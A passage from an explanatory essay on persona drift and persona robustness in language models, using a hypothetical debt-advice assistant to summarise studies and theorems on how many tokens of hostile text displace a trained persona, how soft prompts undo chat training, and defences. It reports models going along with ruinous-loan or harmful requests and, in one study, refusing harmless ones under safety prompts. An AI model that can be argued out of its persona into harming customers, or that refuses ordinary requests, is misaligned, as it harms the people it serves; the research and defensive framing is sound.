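*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reminders help a model keep its persona. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In each of the 1,200 conversations, the student and the friend took 14 turns each. After every four turns, a panel of the same four models rated the student's latest behaviour on an 18-item clinical questionnaire scored from 0 to 54.

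Some versions gave the student a reminder after turns 8, 16 and 24, and others only when the score had moved too far from its starting level. Each reminder was either two general sentences or the complete persona description, and it stayed in the context for one reply. In the most elaborate version, a separate monitor model compared the student's recent behaviour with its initial behaviour and wrote an instruction to correct the difference. The table shows average scores and how much each method slowed the decline after turn 8.

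| What the student received | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| General reminder, on schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| General reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, on schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Timed reminders help, but no method stopped the drift. Sending reminders only after drift appeared was not clearly better than sending them on a fixed schedule. A reminder's effect also seems to wear off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 over intervals without one, although the latter include the steep drop at the start of every conversation.

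Repeating the whole description to the student worked much less well than a specific correction, which suggests that models don't just forget a persona but also fail to apply a description they can read. But the comparison is biased towards the specific correction, because the monitor had scores from the same questionnaire that was later used to measure the result. Leins and colleagues also point out that the method makes several changes at once, including adding a model. Some of the decline may not be a loss of persona. A student who has already described losing the homework has less reason to mention it again, and the panel saw only the latest four turns.

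According to Leins and colleagues, earlier work found that models can keep answering direct questions in character while their spontaneous behaviour drifts. A probe question or questionnaire could miss drift that customers would notice. The debt company should score the assistant's ordinary replies late in a conversation rather than ask it to describe itself.

### Taking the prefix out of the competition

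These experiments used written personas or the models' default character. A soft prompt or prefix occupies the same place in the attention calculation as a system prompt, so any part of the drift caused by lost attention should affect it too. Its only protection is any extra attention weight it gained in training.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, blame this competition for the poor results of prefixes in modern models. When the prefix is long relative to the text, they argue, it drowns out the text, and when the text is long relative to the prefix, the prefix hardly matters. Their remedy starts from the earlier formula for a head's output with a prefix, where t is the output without it:

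t′ = (1 − p)t + p · softmax(qP_Kᵀ/√d)P_V

They change it in three steps:

1. They replace p with a constant, so that the balance between text and prefix no longer depends on length.
2. They approximate the match between a query and a key by φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a simple nonlinear function. The sum over all prefix positions then reduces to a fixed matrix multiplied by φ(q).
3. They train that matrix, M, directly, and drop the remaining constants.

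The result is

t′ = t + φ(q)M

The attention share p no longer appears, so two tokens with the same query receive the same addition whether they come after 10 tokens or 10,000. The customer's words also keep their full weight. The module no longer has positions, keys or cache entries, so it is really an adapter that Wang and colleagues derived from a prefix.

They tested it on three classification tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on one example per class. Averaged over the six combinations, accuracy was 70.0% with the new method, 61.9% with a low-rank update, 60.6% with full retraining and 40.6% with an ordinary prefix. In a mathematics experiment with 50,000 training examples, the new method scored 60.0% on one set of competition problems, against 47.5% for a low-rank update.

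The results show that the new method works, but they are weak evidence about long conversations, and none of the tests involved a persona. Classification involves short inputs, such as a single online comment, so a long transcript can't be the reason a prefix fails there. Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary prefix changed the model's internal representations far more than the other methods did, and that longer prefixes changed them more. This supports their argument that the prefix outweighs a short text, but their argument that a long text outweighs the prefix rests mainly on the formula. Training may also explain part of the gap, because the one learning rate they describe, 0.00002, is low for prefixes and low-rank updates.

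### Why an adapter can still lose its persona

A low-rank update adds the correction (α/r)BAx at every token, and a longer conversation doesn't dilute it. The tenth and ten-thousandth tokens get the same correction if the same vector x reaches the matrix.

But the same vector rarely recurs, because by the ten-thousandth token attention has mixed a great deal of dialogue into x. If the company trained the update on short conversations, it may respond differently to the vectors that arise in long ones.

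The update also can't stop the model from using the transcript as evidence. A model trained to predict text tends to continue it in the same style, and earlier replies indicate what sort of character is speaking. Suppose the debt company's update makes the gentle adviser 400 times as likely as a curt one at the start, and each curt reply is twice as likely to come from the curt adviser. After nine curt replies, the evidence favours the curt adviser by a factor of 2⁹ = 512, which outweighs the initial factor of 400. The real calculation is more complicated, but gentle replies likewise strengthen the gentle character, and too many of them could turn it into a caricature, much as some speakers in the debates of *Point of Order* became easier to recognise over time.

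There is evidence that context can outweigh a trained character. The default manner weakened in the programming sessions and the Assistant character weakened in emotional conversations, though both come largely from training. In Maiya and colleagues' experiment, one earlier answer in the wrong style pulled some trained models out of character.

Direct comparisons are harder to find. On the 2024 benchmark, Bhargava and colleagues' distilled persona stayed nearly constant while the prompted one declined. This is encouraging for adapters, but the test covered only short dialogues with one older kind of model. The persona experiments with soft prompts and prefixes, such as *FATE-5*, weren't designed to test whether a learned persona fades.

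The debt company could find out with the copying method from Ding and colleagues. It would train a prefix and a low-rank update on the same conversations, give both versions the same long transcripts, and compare their next replies at several points. Repeating the test with filler in place of the transcript would show how much of any decline comes from length. If filler weakened the persona only in the prefix version, dilution would be the likely cause, and split-softmax or a heavier prefix might help. If the persona weakened in both versions, but only with real dialogue, the company would have to change the training.

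One way to do that is to distil from long conversations. The teacher would be given the full persona immediately before each reply, perhaps with a monitor's correction, and the student would have to match the teacher's output with only the add-on. This would train the student to stay in character late in a conversation. Another option is to reward consistency over several turns. Leins and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which this kind of training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%.

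## How a persona holds up against input meant to displace it

Some customers will try to change the assistant's persona on purpose. One might want it to approve a loan it has just advised against, and another might enjoy making it rude. Maiya and colleagues used mild instructions to break character, fixed in advance, whereas a determined user can try hundreds of messages and keep whichever works. The debt company can't test every message such a user might write, so it would help to know whether training can guarantee that none of them will work.

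### A proof that some text will work

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, approach this with a framework they call Behavior Expectation Bounds. They give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and describe a model by the average score of the sentences it writes. They then treat the model as a mixture of two components:

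P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₊ is the well-behaved component and P₋ is the badly behaved one. For the debt company, P₊ might be the candid adviser and P₋ might be an adviser who approves any loan. The number α is the weight of P₋ before anyone types anything.

Once a user has typed a text s, Bayes' rule changes the odds of P₋ against P₊ to

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

Any text that P₋ is more likely to produce than P₊ therefore shifts the model towards P₋. Let β be a lower limit on how much an average sentence written by P₋ adds to the logarithm of these odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that β is above zero and that P₋ has an average score of γ or lower, with γ negative, whatever text comes before. They prove that some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The prompt needs at most

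(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Because α appears inside a logarithm, lowering it helps less than one might hope. Making the unwanted component a thousand times less likely adds only 6.9/β sentences to this length.

### Odds of one in a million

Suppose the odds of the loan-approving adviser start at one in a million. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the user needs 13.8 nats (units of evidence measured in natural logarithms) to make the two advisers equally likely. If each token of the user's message adds 0.5 nats, this takes 13.8/0.5 = 27.6, or about 28 tokens.

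| Tokens of evidence | Probability of the unwanted adviser |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 36 | 98% |

The change is abrupt, so a company that tested its assistant only with messages of up to 20 tokens would see the wrong adviser in at most about one in 50 attempts, and could easily conclude that the assistant was safe. Lowering the starting odds to one in a billion would raise the break-even point from 28 tokens to 42.

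From experiments with Meta's Llama 2 models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is 0.25 to 1 nat per token, so 0.5 is a reasonable figure. They put log 1/α between 18 and 30, which means that the unwanted component starts with a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. Even in the least favourable case for the user, with 30 nats to overcome at 5 nats per sentence, six sentences are enough to reach even odds.

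They also checked the prediction on the chat version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. Nobody knows how to extract a real model's unwanted component, so they used a low-rank update to train a stand-in to behave disagreeably. They then gave the chat model longer and longer samples of the stand-in's writing. The chat model's behaviour score fell along roughly the predicted curve, with a fitted turning point at about three sentences. Adding the model's default system prompt delayed the fall by about one sentence.

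### What the proof leaves open

The theorem applies only to behaviours for which the model contains a component, in the sense of a character that keeps up the behaviour once it has appeared. People sometimes summarise it as saying that a user can bring out any behaviour with a probability above zero, which is too broad. Suppose a model gives a curt reply once in a million replies, at random, regardless of the conversation. No prompt can make curtness more likely in this model, because it contains no curt component. Similarly, softmax gives every token some probability, so a model may assign a tiny probability to every rude sentence without containing a rude persona that a user could bring out.

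The most important assumption is therefore that the model is a mixture. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which a model learns to simulate many characters and later training favours one of them. But the theorem also requires the unwanted component to misbehave on average after every possible prompt, including a polite request to stop, and few characters in fiction or on the internet are that consistent. Wolf and colleagues leave for future work the question of how far real models divide into such components.

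If training removed the unwanted component completely, α would be zero, log 1/α would be infinite, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that any prompt works. A developer would find complete removal hard to verify, because a component with a weight of one in ten trillion would never appear in ordinary testing.

The proof also doesn't give users a practical way to find such a prompt, because it constructs one by sampling text from P₋, which users can't do with a real model. However, Wolf and colleagues prove, under one further assumption, that most sufficiently long samples from P₋ work, so users don't need to find one particular prompt. Their experiment also succeeded with a stand-in for P₋. The lengths are upper limits, so shorter prompts may exist.

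In a conversation, the assistant's replies give its persona some protection. When a user asks for something improper and the assistant declines, the refusal becomes part of the text and counts as evidence for the well-behaved component. Under the version of the theorem for conversations, the user has to write more to offset the assistant's replies. With the values measured for agreeableness, the user needs up to about 1.5 extra sentences for each sentence the assistant has written, plus a smaller correction. A user who pastes in one long text meets less of this resistance.

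### Evidence that builds up more slowly

The example assumed that every token supplies the same amount of evidence. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured how the odds of a persona actually change. They asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 whether it would make statements typical of a character, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. Before each question, the model read up to 128 exchanges with answers that fitted the character. In some runs they also steered the model's activations towards or away from the character.

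A simple formula predicted the results. If N is the number of exchanges and m is the strength of the steering, the log odds of the persona are

b + gNᶜ + am

where b is the starting value, g and a are constants, and c lies between 0 and 1. Because c is below 1, each new exchange adds less evidence than the one before. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's real probabilities. It also predicted the number of exchanges at which the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

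This changes the result of the earlier example, in which the gentle adviser began 400 times as likely as the curt one (b = −6.0) and each curt reply doubled the curt adviser's odds (g = 0.69). With c = 1, the curt adviser becomes more likely than the gentle one after nine curt replies. With c = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, it takes 75. Suppose the company doubles the gentle adviser's starting advantage from 6 nats to 12. With c = 1 this doubles the number of curt replies needed, to 18, but with c = 0.5 it quadruples the number, to about 300. If c is below 1, a strong default character therefore withstands more contrary input than the constant-rate calculation suggests.

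Slower accumulation doesn't overturn the theorem, because Nᶜ still grows without limit. Wolf and colleagues extend their argument to a β that shrinks as the prompt gets longer. But real conversations are finite, so a persona with a large enough advantage could withstand the longest text the model can read or the company's software accepts. The debt company could limit the length of a single message without inconveniencing many customers.

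The experiment tested only yes-or-no answers, and a model that agrees with a narcissist's statements in a questionnaire may not act like a narcissist in a long conversation. The formula describes averages over many prompts, so it may not hold for the exceptional prompt that a determined user looks for. The formula also failed when steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect in some models.

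### Why training rarely removes a persona

Much of the usual training for chat models makes unwanted behaviour rarer without eliminating it, and the mathematics of that training suggests why. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, study training that raises a reward r while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. A constant λ sets the size of the penalty. The ideal result gives an answer y to a message x the probability

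π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where π₀ is the original model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each original probability by a positive factor. If the reward for approving a bad loan is 3 points lower than the reward for advising against it, and λ is 0.25, the approval becomes e¹² times less likely relative to the advice, or about 163,000 times. It doesn't become impossible, and with finite rewards it never can.

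If the gap in reward is the same in every conversation, this training subtracts a constant 12 from the log odds of the unwanted answer, just as steering away from it would. A user can offset this with 12 more nats of evidence, or 24 tokens at the rate in the example. DPO, which Maiya and colleagues used to train characters into low-rank updates, solves the same problem in another way. But the formula describes perfect training, and real training may change a model in other ways.

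*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same pattern in real models. It compares the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta further trained to follow instructions. The further training lowered the starting probability of harmful answers and of three unwanted personas. But as the prompt filled up with examples of a behaviour, the estimated probability that the model had adopted it still climbed towards its maximum. Meta's training evidently changed how likely the model was to start in an unwanted character more than it changed the model's ability to pick one up from examples.

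Arora and colleagues also trained small models to imitate five artificial sources of text, and then to prefer one. Light training on examples from the favoured source mainly changed the probability the models initially gave each source. More of it also damaged what the models knew about the other four, and DPO affected their knowledge of all five. Larger models needed more training before the disfavoured sources stopped coming back. So heavier training might erase a persona, but with some damage to the rest of the model, and it is unclear how much damage this would do in a large model.

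These results don't prove that language models reason by Bayes' rule, and Arora and colleagues don't claim they do, because formulas with no connection to Bayes' rule fitted their data about as well. But in the small models, the Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of each curve from the first 5%, with an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the next best formula. If this held for large models, the debt company could measure how its assistant responds to short attempts and estimate how long an attempt would have to be to succeed.

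### Prefixes and adapters under pressure

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to any rule that assigns probabilities to text, so it covers both a frozen model with a prefix and a model with a low-rank update. Both add-ons can lower α, but they probably differ in how reliably they keep it low.

A prefix can make the model much more likely to choose the gentle adviser, but it can't delete the characters the company doesn't want. A long hostile message would reduce the prefix's share of attention and could also supply evidence for another character. With the softmax weight of 200 assumed earlier, pasting in 1,800 tokens reduces the prefix's share to 10%. In the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, the starting value b would move back towards the frozen model's default while gNᶜ grew. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a trained persona prefix.

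Wolf and colleagues prove that a written system prompt lengthens the text a user needs to displace the persona, in proportion to the prompt's own length. With the values measured for agreeableness and a 90% guarantee, a four-sentence system prompt adds about nine sentences to the upper limit on that text. This estimate is generous, as the default prompt in their experiment added only about one sentence. The theorem also assumes that the well-behaved component could have written the prompt, so it doesn't extend to trained vectors. A soft prompt may do better than text of the same length, since six trained vectors could convey more about a coin's bias than any six flips.

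A low-rank update doesn't lose attention share as a message gets longer, so its effect on the starting odds should weaken less. It can also change how the model interprets the message, so in principle the model could be trained to stop treating hostile text as evidence for a hostile character.

But training could also make the persona easier to displace. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times smaller for a pretrained model without chat training than for the chat model. They conjecture that chat training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so that each sentence of bad behaviour shifts the model further. Suppose training lowers the odds of an unwanted persona from one in a hundred to one in a million, but raises the evidence per token from 0.1 to 0.5 nats. A user would then need only 28 tokens to reach even odds, down from 46. An update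 that made the gentle adviser very easy to tell apart from every other persona might therefore make the assistant more dependable with ordinary customers but easier for a hostile one to push out of its persona.

### Conditional distance

If a user can displace almost any persona with enough text, the useful measurement is how much it takes. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring this with soft prompts. The tester chooses a behaviour, trains soft prompts of different lengths to produce it in a frozen model, and looks for the shortest one that succeeds. If L(n) is the loss on examples of the behaviour with the best soft prompt of n vectors, the conditional distance for a threshold T is

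C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

A small distance means the behaviour is close to what the model does anyway. One of Nordby's models, with 160 million weights, repeated a single token almost perfectly when given a soft prompt of four vectors. Predicting chess moves was much further away. At 1,024 vectors, the loss was still falling slightly and many of the moves were illegal. When there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the prompt length at which extra vectors stop helping.

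Nordby also tested how much input it takes to undo chat training. TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, has a pretrained version and a chat version. He trained soft prompts to make each version better at predicting ordinary web text, the task both had originally learned. The table gives the loss on text outside the training set.

| Vectors in the soft prompt | Pretrained model | Chat model | Difference |
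|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With a soft prompt of four vectors, the chat model predicted web text slightly better than the pretrained model did without one. Not all of this improvement came from undoing chat training, because the pretrained model, which had no chat training, also improved with a soft prompt. With 64 vectors, its loss fell by 0.0249, presumably because the soft prompt adapted it to this particular collection of web pages, while the chat model's loss fell by 0.0407. The difference in loss between the two models is therefore a fairer measure of how much chat training was undone. Sixteen vectors closed about three fifths of that gap, and 64 closed little more.

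The chat model's character changed, but it didn't disappear. In the sample outputs, the model with the soft prompt was still much more likely than the pretrained model to produce dialogue, and far more likely than the original chat model to go along with questionable requests. Nordby's explanation for the surviving chat behaviour is that the web text contained few formatted dialogues, so the training created little pressure to suppress it. The loss is therefore a better measure of how well the model predicts web pages than of its persona, and the evidence on character comes from a handful of samples. TinyLlama is also a very small model, and its chat training may have been shallow.

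The debt company could adapt the test to compare the persona prefix with the low-rank update. It would write a few hundred replies in which the assistant approves ruinous loans, then train soft prompts of 1, 4, 16 and 64 vectors to make each version produce such replies. If 4 vectors were enough for the prefix version and the other needed 64, the company would have a good reason to choose the low-rank update. It should place the soft prompts where a customer's message would go, since a customer can't write anything in front of the prefix.

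Ordinary users can't carry out this test as an attack, because training a soft prompt requires gradients computed from the model's weights, and a chat window accepts only text. Trained vectors can also produce outputs that words can't, so a persona that gives way to 16 vectors may still resist anything a customer could type. Resisting 64 vectors is a harder test than most customers could set, but it doesn't guarantee that the persona is robust, because training a soft prompt can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's character. Nordby had too little computing power to train most of his soft prompts to completion, and single vectors made both versions of TinyLlama worse.

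### Trained vectors as a defence

Developers can also use soft prompts to protect a model. A common safeguard is a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests, but its effect varies widely. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) reports that one early Mistral model still complied with 55% of harmful requests when it had a short safety prompt. Models with extensive safety training sometimes refused harmless requests once they had such a prompt.

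Their explanation is that a written safety prompt moves the model's internal activations in the direction associated with refusal, for harmful and harmless requests alike. They therefore developed Directed Representation Optimization, which turns the written prompt into a soft prompt and trains it while the model stays frozen. The training uses the activations at the last token of each request, reduced to the four directions in which they vary most. It adjusts the soft prompt to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it.

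A persona needs the same kind of selectivity. If the debt company's assistant had a written instruction never to change its behaviour, it might refuse a request for shorter answers as firmly as a request for a ruinous loan. The company could collect examples of each kind of request and train a soft prompt to separate them. However, nobody seems to have shown that attempts to displace a persona lie along one direction as closely as refusals do.

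*The Safety Operator* (2026) notes that developers can't use these trained vectors with a commercial model that accepts only text. Its method can also produce a readable English suffix. The text-only restriction doesn't affect the debt company, which runs its own copy of the model.

Another defence is to have the model write several replies and send only the one that best fits the persona. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that this method, known as best-of-N, comes close to the highest reward possible for a given departure from the original model, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods fall well short. But it adds little protection against a hostile user. Wolf and colleagues prove that choosing among n replies raises the upper limit on the text the user needs to displace the persona by only (log n)/β sentences. For 100 replies, log n is 4.6 nats, or about nine tokens at the rate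 in the example, so the company would pay for 100 replies to every message to make the user type one more short sentence.

Any such defence needs testing against attacks designed to defeat it, because a soft prompt trained on last year's hostile messages may do well on those and poorly on new ones. The company can use conditional distance for this too. It would load the protective vectors, freeze them along with the model, and train a new opposing soft prompt against the combination. If it takes 4 opposing vectors to displace the persona without the defence and 5 with it, the defence has added very little, even if it performs well on a fixed list of attacks.
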